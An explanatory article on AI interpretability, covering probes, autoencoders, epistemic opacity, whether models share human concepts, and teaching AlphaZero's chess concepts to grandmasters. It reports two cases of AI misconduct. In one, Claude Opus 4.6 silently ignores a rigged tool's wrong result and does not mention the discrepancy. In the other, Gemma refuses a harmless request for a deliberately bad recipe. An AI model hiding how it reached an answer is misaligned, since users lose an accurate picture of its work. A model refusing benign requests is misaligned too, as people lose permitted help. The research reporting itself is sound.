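# Can People Read the Concepts Inside Advanced AI, and Check What It Produces?

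## How a network stores what it learns, and what the verification gap is

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through long chains of arithmetic. Instead of a programmer writing its rules by hand, an automatic training procedure adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the outputs are right often enough. Whatever the network learns about grammar or chemistry is stored in those numbers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks trained mainly on text.

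Engineers can look at every number in a network, but they mostly cannot tell what the numbers mean. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out, partly because people who rely on an AI system want to know how it reached an answer, and partly because a system that outperforms people may have learned something they would like to learn too. Other researchers check only the system's output, and either approach can succeed where the other fails.

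### Layers and activations

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of processing stages called layers. Each layer computes new lists from the ones it receives, and the last layer's lists determine which token the model is likely to produce next. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each activation. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) likens activations to the firing patterns of neurons in a brain, but people studying such a model can easily record every activation, while neuroscientists can't easily record every neuron.

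A typical network spreads one concept over many numbers, and each number helps represent many concepts. Rarely does one number stand for a single thing, say the 212th for "French" and the 213th for "plural". Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, contrasts this with conventional scientific models, where most variables stand for one identifiable thing in the world.

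### Directions and probes

A concept that is spread over many numbers can still be easy to find if it always leaves the same pattern in them. Researchers call such a pattern a direction. Take a toy network with two numbers per activation, and suppose that the direction for "this text is about food" is (0.8, 0.6). To see how far an activation points that way, multiply the matching entries and add the products, an operation known as the dot product. For the activation (3, 4):

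3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8

For the activation (3, −4), the sum is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the food concept is absent, even though the first entry is the same as before. The same arithmetic applies to real activations, which have hundreds or thousands of entries.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes the usual way to find a concept's direction. Researchers collect some inputs that contain the concept and some that do not, record the network's activations for both groups at one layer, and fit a simple classifier that separates the two groups with a flat boundary. The direction is perpendicular to that boundary. A simple classifier trained to predict one property from activations is called a probe.

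Directions can reveal things that other explanations do not. In one experiment that Yeh and colleagues review, researchers used pictures with captions, such as a photograph of a taxi with the word "cab" below it. They built some image classifiers that relied on the caption and others that relied on the object, and asked fifty participants to say which kind they were looking at. With maps that highlighted the important pixels, 52% got it right, which is close to guessing. Participants were almost always right when they instead saw scores for how consistently a small push along each concept's direction raised the classifier's confidence.

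*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the claim "networks store concepts as directions" can be judged true or false only for a specific model, layer, concept and set of data. The most famous example of the idea is word arithmetic: take the list of numbers for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". But the survey reports that one well-known set of word representations solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. Some concepts do not form a straight direction at all. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which makes sense because the week repeats.

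### Present in the network, or used by it?

A successful probe shows that information is present in an activation, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers need an intervention, in which they change an internal state and see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

Erasing a direction is one of the simplest interventions. In the toy example, the activation (3, 4) scored 4.8 on the food direction. Subtracting 4.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.84, 2.88) leaves (−0.84, 1.12), whose dot product with the food direction is 0. The part of the activation at right angles to the food direction stays the same. If later layers depend on the food direction, the output should change.

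Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, probed a small puzzle-solving network that works by repeatedly revising an internal state, without writing down any steps. On Sudoku, their probes could tell from that state, with about 88% accuracy, whether a cell broke the rule for its row, column or box. Erasing the probes' directions did about as little damage as erasing random ones, whereas wiping the whole state at every step lowered the network's accuracy in filling cells by some 19 percentage points. By this test, the network needed its internal state to solve the puzzle, but not the directions that people could read in it.

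A network may hold the same information in several places, so erasing one direction can leave copies behind, which makes such null results harder to interpret. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reviews earlier work on the difference between information that can be decoded from a network and information the network uses. That work came to require that an intervention remove all of the targeted property and nothing else. Erasing a single direction may not meet that standard, so the Sudoku result is stronger evidence that the network doesn't use those directions than that it doesn't use the information.

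Language models show the same split, though not uniformly. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) covers the relation between a thing and the category above it in four models. In two Llama models, the relation was fairly easy to decode, and its directions influenced the output a fair amount. In Qwen3 14B, it was often decodable, but its directions only weakly controlled which word came next. Munigety found an intermediate case while studying how GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a sentence. Some features, which are units of meaning that an analysis claims to find in activations, responded strongly to particular names. Switching one off weakened the model's preference for the matching name, as predicted, but with fifteen switched off at once the model was still right on 98% of the prompts.

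### Rebuilding an activation

Probes find only what somebody thought to look for. An autoencoder avoids this limit. It consists of two networks, one that converts an input into another form and one that reconstructs the input from that form alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to label examples. If people can read the intermediate form, it also serves as a description of the input. Sparse autoencoders use a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features as the intermediate form, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) use ordinary sentences.

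The usual score for the rebuilding is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the average activation)

The squared error is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. Suppose the original activation is (3, 4), the autoencoder rebuilds it as (3, 3), and the average activation is (1, 1). The rebuilt version has a squared error of 0² + 1² = 1, while guessing the average would give 2² + 3² = 13. The score is 1 − 1/13, or about 0.92. In practice, researchers average both errors over many activations before dividing. A score of 1 means perfect rebuilding, and 0 means no better than guessing the average.

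Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report scores of 0.6 to 0.8 for descriptions in plain English, so a few paragraphs can recover much of an activation, which is a long list of numbers. But the score treats all errors alike, so a rebuilt activation can score 0.92 and still lack the one detail that later layers depend on. The score also doesn't measure whether the descriptions are true.

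An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A plausible explanation sounds right to a reader, while a faithful one is true of what the internal state holds and does. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a royal chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, as something the text referred to. A passage on that subject might cite the chronicle, but this one did not mention it.

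Anyone can catch that mistake by reading the passage. When an explanation is about what the model will do next, there is no passage to check it against, so researchers have to test it by intervening on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, the first line of a rhyming couplet. The NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, the word that would end the couplet. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned the difference between the two versions into a direction, and added it to the activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, so the description had captured part of what drove the rhyme, but not all of it.

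### Three ways of being unreadable

Philosophers of science were discussing processes that nobody can follow before language models existed. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the most influential definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, all the elements of the process that matter to knowing whether its result is right. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know them all. San Pedro stresses in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that ordinary opacity can decrease as a person learns more, while essential opacity cannot fall below a level set by what the person is capable of, so no human could remove the opacity that is essential for human beings.

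Humphreys held that simulations are essentially opaque to people because they perform too many computations too quickly for any person or group to follow. Every large language model easily meets that standard, since it performs billions of multiplications to produce a single word. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, doubts the standard. If the elements that matter are large chunks of a computation, there are few of them and a scientist may well know them all, but if they are single additions, it is hard to see why anyone would need to know each one. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits neural networks better, because every number in them is available but having the numbers explains almost nothing.

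It also helps to separate three situations that people tend to lump together when they call a network unreadable.

A network can store information that nobody has yet found a way to read. Lee and colleagues describe a network that learned from records of the board game Othello. Researchers first probed its activations for black and white pieces, with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. The network had stored the position all along, and the first probes did poorly because they looked for the wrong categories, though their low accuracy might have suggested that the network stored the board in some tangled form.

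Other states may be readable only with great effort. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) discusses a method from Anthropic that builds a simplified stand-in for a language model and draws diagrams of how the model gets from prompt to answer. The method produced interpretable diagrams for only about 35% of prompts, and the stand-in didn't capture parts of the computation, which were left as unexplained error.

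The last possibility is that a state is unreadable in principle. In a 2017 paper that Ratti discusses, Alvarado and Humphreys noted that a network's representations may not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts, and asked whether some might be permanently unknowable. Unlike having too many steps to follow, this problem could not be solved with extra time and staff, because people would lack the concepts. It is also very hard to confirm, because a failed probe looks much the same in all three situations. The Othello network, for example, would have been easy to misjudge.

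### The verification gap

The verification gap is the difference between what an AI system produces or relies on and what people can check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a similar "Measurability Gap" between what AI agents can carry out and what people can afford to verify. In the paper's model, the cost of automating work falls exponentially, while human time and experience limit how cheaply anyone can verify it, so the gap widens. This is a theoretical argument rather than a measurement. It also mainly concerns what AI systems produce, while the verification gap includes the internal process that led to it.

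Checking the result is enough for some purposes. Ratti gives the example of networks that sort tumours into molecular types. Biologists cannot use such a network to explain how a cancer works, but they can compare its classifications with clinical and laboratory measurements. In mathematics, a computer can check every line of a proof that no person has followed.

A correct answer can leave it unclear how the model reached it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. A reader could confirm the answer by hand but would wrongly assume that it came from the tool. The researchers needed NLA descriptions and a separate method for tracing which features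 influenced the output to find that the model had worked out 491 before the tool ran and had relied mostly on that earlier figure.

A program can also be easy to follow even when its output is hard to check. Beisbart separates what a simulation shows about its own model from what scientists conclude about the real world, using a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres as an example. A very simple program could produce that figure by multiplying an assumed rise of 4.4 millimetres a year by 100 years. A schoolchild could follow the whole calculation, but nobody alive today is likely to be able to check whether the sea really is 0.44 metres higher a century from now.

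## Do networks and people arrive at the same concepts?

How well people can read a network depends partly on whether its concepts resemble theirs. To probe for food, a person has to supply examples of it, and an NLA's description can only use words that people have. If a network's concepts differ from people's, both methods will miss them or describe them badly.

### Reasons to expect a match

Networks and people learn about the same world, and its structure may lead them to similar concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed this in 2021, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. According to the hypothesis, only a small summary of a physical system is relevant to things far away from it, and the concepts people use are such summaries. Very different minds would then learn roughly the same concepts.

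*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may describe the world in different terms. Suppose they are observing two distant chunks of gas at the same temperature, and Alice's description uses temperature. She can work out the temperature from either chunk alone, and once she knows it, she can learn nothing more about the molecules in one chunk from those in the other. Bob's description must also account for everything the two chunks have in common, including their temperature, so it must contain enough information to work out the temperature.

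Conversely, only concepts with both properties are certain to translate. Bob could use the complete state of either chunk as his description, so if Alice's concept could not be worked out from each chunk alone, one of these choices would leave Bob without it. Some systems have no concept with both properties. The theorem also guarantees only that Bob has the information, which may still be hard to extract.

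A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that useful concepts need not be unique. Competing schools of scientists describe the same phenomenon in different terms, and more than one description can work.

Language models learn from text that people wrote, which is another reason they might pick up human concepts. The word "bird", for example, already groups thousands of species. Such categories are also efficient, since a learner that knows something is a bird can guess that it has feathers and lays eggs without storing those facts for each species.

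### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, including images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal reality behind appearances. They expected this because few internal representations work well for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

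They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some training methods make two observations, a and b, similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance:

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

If a and b each occur 10% of the time and occur together 4% of the time, the ratio is 0.04 ÷ 0.01 = 4, so the similarity is positive. Suppose that every event produces exactly one image and one caption. The probabilities are then the same for images as for captions, so both kinds of network end up with the same similarities. Real images and captions don't match this exactly. Huh and colleagues doubted that language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

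The main experiment in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" used captioned images from Wikipedia. Language models that were better at predicting text organised the captions more like the way vision models organised the images. But the highest similarity score was only 0.16 out of 1, and the paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

### How to measure likeness

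Two networks' activations cannot be compared entry by entry, because the 212th number in one has nothing to do with the 212th in the other. Researchers instead compare how each network arranges the same items. The measure behind the 0.16 is nearest-neighbour overlap, which takes four steps:

1. Feed the same items to both networks and record an activation for each.
2. For each item, list the k items with the closest activations, separately for each network.
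3. Count how many items appear on both lists, and divide by k.
4. Average the result over all items.

Take a toy case with five items, in which each activation is a single number. An image model places cat at 0, fox at 2, dog at 5, car at 20 and truck at 22. A language model places fox at 0, dog at 3, cat at 4, car at 20 and truck at 22. With k = 2, the lists are:

| Item | Image model | Language model | Overlap |
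|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | fox, dog | dog, fox | 2/2 |
| Fox | cat, dog | dog, cat | 2/2 |
| Dog | fox, cat | cat, fox | 2/2 |
| Car | truck, dog | truck, cat | 1/2 |
| Truck | car, dog | car, cat | 1/2 |

The average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.8. Part of that score could be chance, because unrelated models would also overlap somewhat. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the expected overlap by chance is k ÷ (n − 1) for n items, which here is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

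With k = 1, only the car and the truck have the same nearest neighbour in both models, and the score falls to 0.4, against 0.25 by chance. Both models separate animals from vehicles, but the animal closest to the cat is the fox in the image model and the dog in the language model. This difference doesn't show up in the score when k is larger.

In another common method, researchers list the similarity of every pair of items in each network, then compute the correlation between the two lists.

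### What later tests found

Gröger and colleagues found that some measures give larger networks higher similarity scores even when there is no real similarity. Measures that use overall geometry give higher scores when activations contain more numbers. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair, so a high score by chance is more likely. To correct for both effects, Gröger's team shuffled the captions so they no longer matched their images, recomputed the scores many times, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced.

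After this correction, most of the evidence for convergence in overall geometry disappeared. On one standard measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models, though not at the same distances.

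Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the neighbour result in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The original test used only 1,024 image–caption pairs, so an item's nearest neighbours were often not very similar to it. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car to a car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable only when they let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so they argue that the original test measured agreement on broad categories.

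Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute the fall at least partly to the measure itself, because ten neighbours cover a shorter distance in a denser collection. That can't be the whole explanation, because the overlap between pairs of vision models and between pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same test. Koepke and colleagues also gave the language models more detailed captions. Similarity to the vision models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words, well below the similarity between two vision models. The best-supported reading is that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

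Even a high similarity score doesn't prove that two networks have the same concepts. Two image classifiers might both place huskies near wolves, one because of the animals' shape and the other because of snow in the background. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on similar grounds that matching structure is not enough to show what a network represents, and recommends looking at how the network uses that structure in a task. The choice of test items also matters, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out. Similarity between two networks isn't evidence about people unless the comparison includes people's judgements.

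### Evidence that language models recover human concepts

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared how a language model and people represent 1,854 everyday objects. They gave Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, example definitions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, and then a new definition followed by only an arrow. With 24 examples, the model produced the right word 89% of the time. They took the activation at the last arrow as the model's representation of the object and compared it with several kinds of human data.

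In one test, people rated the similarity of 999 pairs of words. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with similarities computed from the model, and 0.46 with those from an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. In another test, people looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The model's activations predicted 52% of their choices. Guessing would predict 33%, and no method could predict more than about 68%, because people disagree with each other.

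Directions between activations also correlated with human judgments. To rank animals by size, the researchers subtracted the activation for "ant" from that for "whale" and measured how far each animal's activation lay along the resulting direction. They repeated this for 52 combinations of a category and a property, and the correlation with human ratings was above 0.5 in 48 of them.

The activations also predicted brain activity in three people who were looking at pictures of the objects. The predictions were less accurate in the regions that handle the early stages of vision, and the largest differences from human judgements involved colour and texture. A model trained only on text might well have trouble with visual properties like these.

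These are strong results for a system trained only to predict text. But the definitions came from people, so each prompt already picked out a human concept. The experiment shows that the model can represent such a concept when given a description of it, but not that it relies on the same concepts the rest of the time. Xu and colleagues note that language models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

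### Evidence of divergence

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared human categories with the internal representations of more than 40 language models. The human data came from classic psychology experiments in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories. For each model, the study automatically grouped the items by how similar their internal representations were, then measured how well the groups matched the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models' best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models a hundred times larger. This result does not fit well with the idea that models' concepts become more like human ones as the models get larger.

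The models matched human judgments less well within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. If a model's representations reflected this, "robin" would lie closer to "bird" than "penguin" does. For most models, the correlation between closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2.

Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off between compression and meaning. They score a set of categories by adding two quantities, where a lower total is more efficient:

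total = complexity + β × spread

Complexity is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. Identifying one of eight animals takes 3 bits. If the animals fall into two groups of four, identifying one within a known group takes 2 bits, so the complexity is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Spread is the average squared distance between an item's representation and the centre of its group, and β, set to 1 in the paper, is the weight given to spread.

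The models' groups had lower totals than the human categories in every comparison. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that preserve more nuance. The comparison is weaker evidence than the typicality result, because the human categories were likely to have higher totals anyway. The grouping algorithm works by making the spread small, and nobody designed the human categories to do that.

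The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues gave the model full definitions and worked examples, whereas the typicality scores come mainly from representations of single words without context. A network may hold more human-like detail than tests on single words reveal. But Shani and colleagues also tested words in context, and the layers that separated categories best did even worse on typicality.

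Chess provides a test that doesn't involve language. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network with 270 million parameters and 18 layers that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained probes for six concepts that chess players use, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (well-protected forward squares for a knight). At layers 2 and 5, their best type of probe was right about 80 to 85% of the time. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50 to 65%, when guessing would give about 50%.

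They also collected 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorised openings are useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on these positions, with accuracy for knight outposts falling from 84% to 72%.

Lomasov and colleagues go further than the evidence when they describe the later layers as increasingly alien. Late layers need to hold whatever helps choose the next move, and the network may discard a concept once it is no longer needed. It may also store the concept in a form that these probes can't read, as happened at first with the Othello network. The probes are also a reason for doubt, because the type that received the most information from the network did worst.

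The older evidence from image classifiers is clearer. In the 2010s, researchers found that they could make a network classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon by adding noise too faint for people to see. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that such errors, which many had taken for a simple malfunction, arise because networks also use patterns that people don't, and that these patterns do predict the right answer in ordinary photographs. For example, the fine texture of a sweater may reliably distinguish it from other clothes, though people go by its shape.

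### Human concepts, other concepts and single units

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, examines a view common among machine learning researchers. On this view, networks perform tasks that people perform with concepts, so they must have learned the same concepts, and they store each one in its own unit, such as a single artificial neuron. Freiesleben accepts that networks perform well and treats the other two claims separately. For part of a network to represent a concept, it must respond when the concept is present, and removing that part must damage whatever the network uses the concept for.

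The evidence that networks learn human concepts is mixed. Engineers can reuse parts of a network trained on one task for another, so the network must have learned more than the quirks of one dataset. But the patterns it learned can be reliable without being ones that people use. Researchers have also found directions for human concepts that influence a network's output. For example, one image classifier relied on red, yellow and blue to recognise fire engines. These directions can be misleading. If every basketball in the examples is orange, the direction for "basketball" may really stand for "orange". Given the panda and sweater examples, Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that the great majority of useful concepts are ones people don't use.

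The evidence for single units is weaker. One influential study compared the image regions that activated a unit with the regions that people had labelled with a concept, and counted an overlap of as little as 4% as a match. The best examples reached only about 30%. In one network, as many as 37 units matched "airplane". Removing matched units reduced accuracy on the relevant class by about 8% on average. Researchers still dispute how readable individual neurons are, but the directions found by Xu and colleagues illustrate that a network can store a human concept without a dedicated unit.

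### What would widen the gap

Most of the evidence for human-like concepts comes from systems that learned from human text or from photographs that people took and labelled. Developers also often try to make AI systems behave like people, which Huh and colleagues list as a separate possible cause of convergence.

Training by self-play removes much of this influence. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Its training rewarded winning, whether or not people would recognise the concepts it used, and researchers later found chess concepts in it that were unfamiliar to people. Narrow goals should have a similar effect. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that are good at many tasks, and accept that a system with one purpose may find shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of reality.

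Data that people cannot perceive would probably widen the gap. Koepke and colleagues draw on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that every animal lives in its own perceptual world, made up of heat differences for a tick and echoes for a bat. If images and captions of the same scenes already lead to different arrangements of the details, a network that learns from signals outside the human senses could differ much more. Huh and colleagues suggest that two systems can become alike only to the extent that their inputs share information. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee would not help, because it applies only when both sides make the same predictions, and a network with data that people lack may predict things that people cannot.

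## Teaching people a concept found inside a machine

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so it is a good place to look for concepts that people lack. Earlier work, such as McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many concepts in it that chess players already use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched it for concepts missing from human play, then tested whether four of the world's best players could learn them.

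They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means that whoever learns the concept can use it to do something, and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant.

### Finding the direction behind a plan

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses those estimates to explore possible continuations. After searching, AlphaZero has one line of play that it prefers and others that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept might explain the preference, and that it would appear as a direction in the network's activations. They looked for it in four steps:

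1. Record the network's activations at one layer along the preferred line, move by move.
2. Do the same along a worse line from the same position.
3. Find the directions on which the preferred line scores at least as high as the worse one at every move.
4. Among those directions, choose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs.

If v is the direction, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at move t on the preferred and worse lines, the problem is:

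minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

This is a convex optimisation problem, so any solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall, and a computer can find it reliably. Minimising the total size of the entries tends to set most of them to zero, which removes irrelevant parts.

In a toy case with two moves, suppose the preferred line has activations (3, 1) and (4, 2), and the worse line has (1, 1) and (2, 3). The differences are (2, 0) and (2, −1). Suppose also that the preferred line must lead by at least 1 on each move, since a direction made of zeros would otherwise qualify. The direction (0.5, −0.5) gives leads of 1 and 1.5, and (0.5, 0) gives leads of 1 and 1, so both qualify. The method picks (0.5, 0), which uses only the first activation, because the absolute values of its entries have the smaller sum, 0.5 rather than 1.

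Many directions can separate one pair of lines, so the researchers narrowed the options by adding worse lines that branched off later in the plan. They ignored pairs that AlphaZero rated about equally, because its choice between them might have been arbitrary. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

To decide where in the network to look, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through it and counted how many independent directions the activations covered at each layer. At layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 and the human games 7,857. Layer 23 showed a similar difference, so they searched those two layers. To favour concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, they used only positions where two versions of it, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

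### Keeping what is teachable and new

Many of the directions found this way stand for familiar concepts or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered the directions in two stages.

The first stage required examples of each concept. A position counted as an example if, at every move, AlphaZero's preferred line scored at least as high on the concept's direction as a worse line. For the student, the researchers used the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20% of the best moves. They trained it to copy the finished version's moves on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

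Students learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions. A short course of examples could replace 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. But students taught with a concept's examples also improved more on random positions than students taught with random positions did. The examples seem to have been better chess lessons in general, as well as lessons in a particular concept.

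This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The next compared each remaining direction with the patterns in human and AlphaZero games. The researchers extracted a set of basic patterns from each collection's activations, rebuilt the direction from a limited number of them, and measured the error:

novelty = error using patterns from human games − error using patterns from AlphaZero's games

The researchers kept a concept only if the result was positive for every number of patterns they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first stage. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first stage and 17 or 18 would pass both.

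A positive score means a concept fits AlphaZero's play better than it fits grandmasters' play. Someone may still have had the idea before, since players may understand plans they rarely get to carry out. Schut and colleagues accept that judging novelty is partly subjective, because any new chess concept will resemble older ones, such as giving up a piece for a long-term advantage.

### Four grandmasters

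The four participants had all won world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

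| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, but the printed counts work out to 9.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn were still on h7, the same plan would lose. Players know each of these ideas separately, but the combination was unfamiliar. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles on it beforehand and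 two of four afterwards.

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is statistically significant. A cruder test that counts only rises and falls is less decisive, because eight or more rises among ten changes would happen about 5% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely.

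The bigger weakness is that the paper describes no control group. Players might have improved as much by studying any difficult AlphaZero positions, and the results from the student networks are a reason to take that possibility seriously. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues reply that top players look for such moves anyway, which is plausible but untested. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and with only four per concept, luck could matter a lot. But the players' study time was fixed, and they might have learned more with more time. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

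The study is evidence that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts from a machine, but even a much larger trial of this kind could not show that they can learn all of them. The grandmasters saw only concepts that another system had already been able to learn from examples. Each concept also had to be a single direction in which most of the entries are zero, so the method would have missed any concept stored in a more complex way.

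The 97.6% also includes candidates that were already familiar and others that weren't general enough to teach, so it isn't the share that nobody could learn. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, so what it could learn is only a rough guide to what a person can.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples alone, and the researchers had trouble saying what the examples had in common. They summarised one concept roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warned that any label would oversimplify. Players who share a concept but have no word for it can't easily discuss it or combine it with other concepts.

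Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for concepts found inside AI, arguing that existing words mislead. In 2017, OpenAI found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume that the unit responds to what they mean by sentiment, whereas a new word would remind them that it may differ. A good new word would also leave out enough detail to be useful in many situations, unlike a full account of the network's arithmetic.

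An obvious objection is that people can describe anything with existing words, if they use enough of them. Hewitt and colleagues grant that this may be possible, but compare it to living without the word "house" and having to explain the idea every time. Without that word, nobody could form "houseboat" or "courthouse" either. This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it does not support the "can't" in the paper's title, because people can still understand a long description.

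The method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary. Like any other token, the new word gets its own list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until prompts containing the word produce the desired kind of answer. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

In one experiment, Gemma, an open model from Google, scored several of its own answers to each question. The researchers trained a new word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so that it would stand for Gemma's own idea of "good". When they used the word to ask for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good, Gemma refused, saying it could not provide unsafe recipes. The answers it scored lowest were often refusals, so the word helped show what Gemma counts as a bad answer. The effect was modest. By Gemma's own scoring, "extremely good" answers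 averaged 3.8 out of 5, and "extremely not good" ones averaged 3.2.

### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, took this further by asking the model to define its new words. They trained one word for each of seven kinds of answer, using 2,100 examples per word. A typical prompt was a question followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank. The training examples never described what the word meant, but the model could often describe it when asked.

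A model may of course invent a definition. To check, the researchers put the definition into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. Its score is the share of the distance between ordinary answers and the training examples that the definition covers:

score = (result with the definition − ordinary result) ÷ (training examples − ordinary result)

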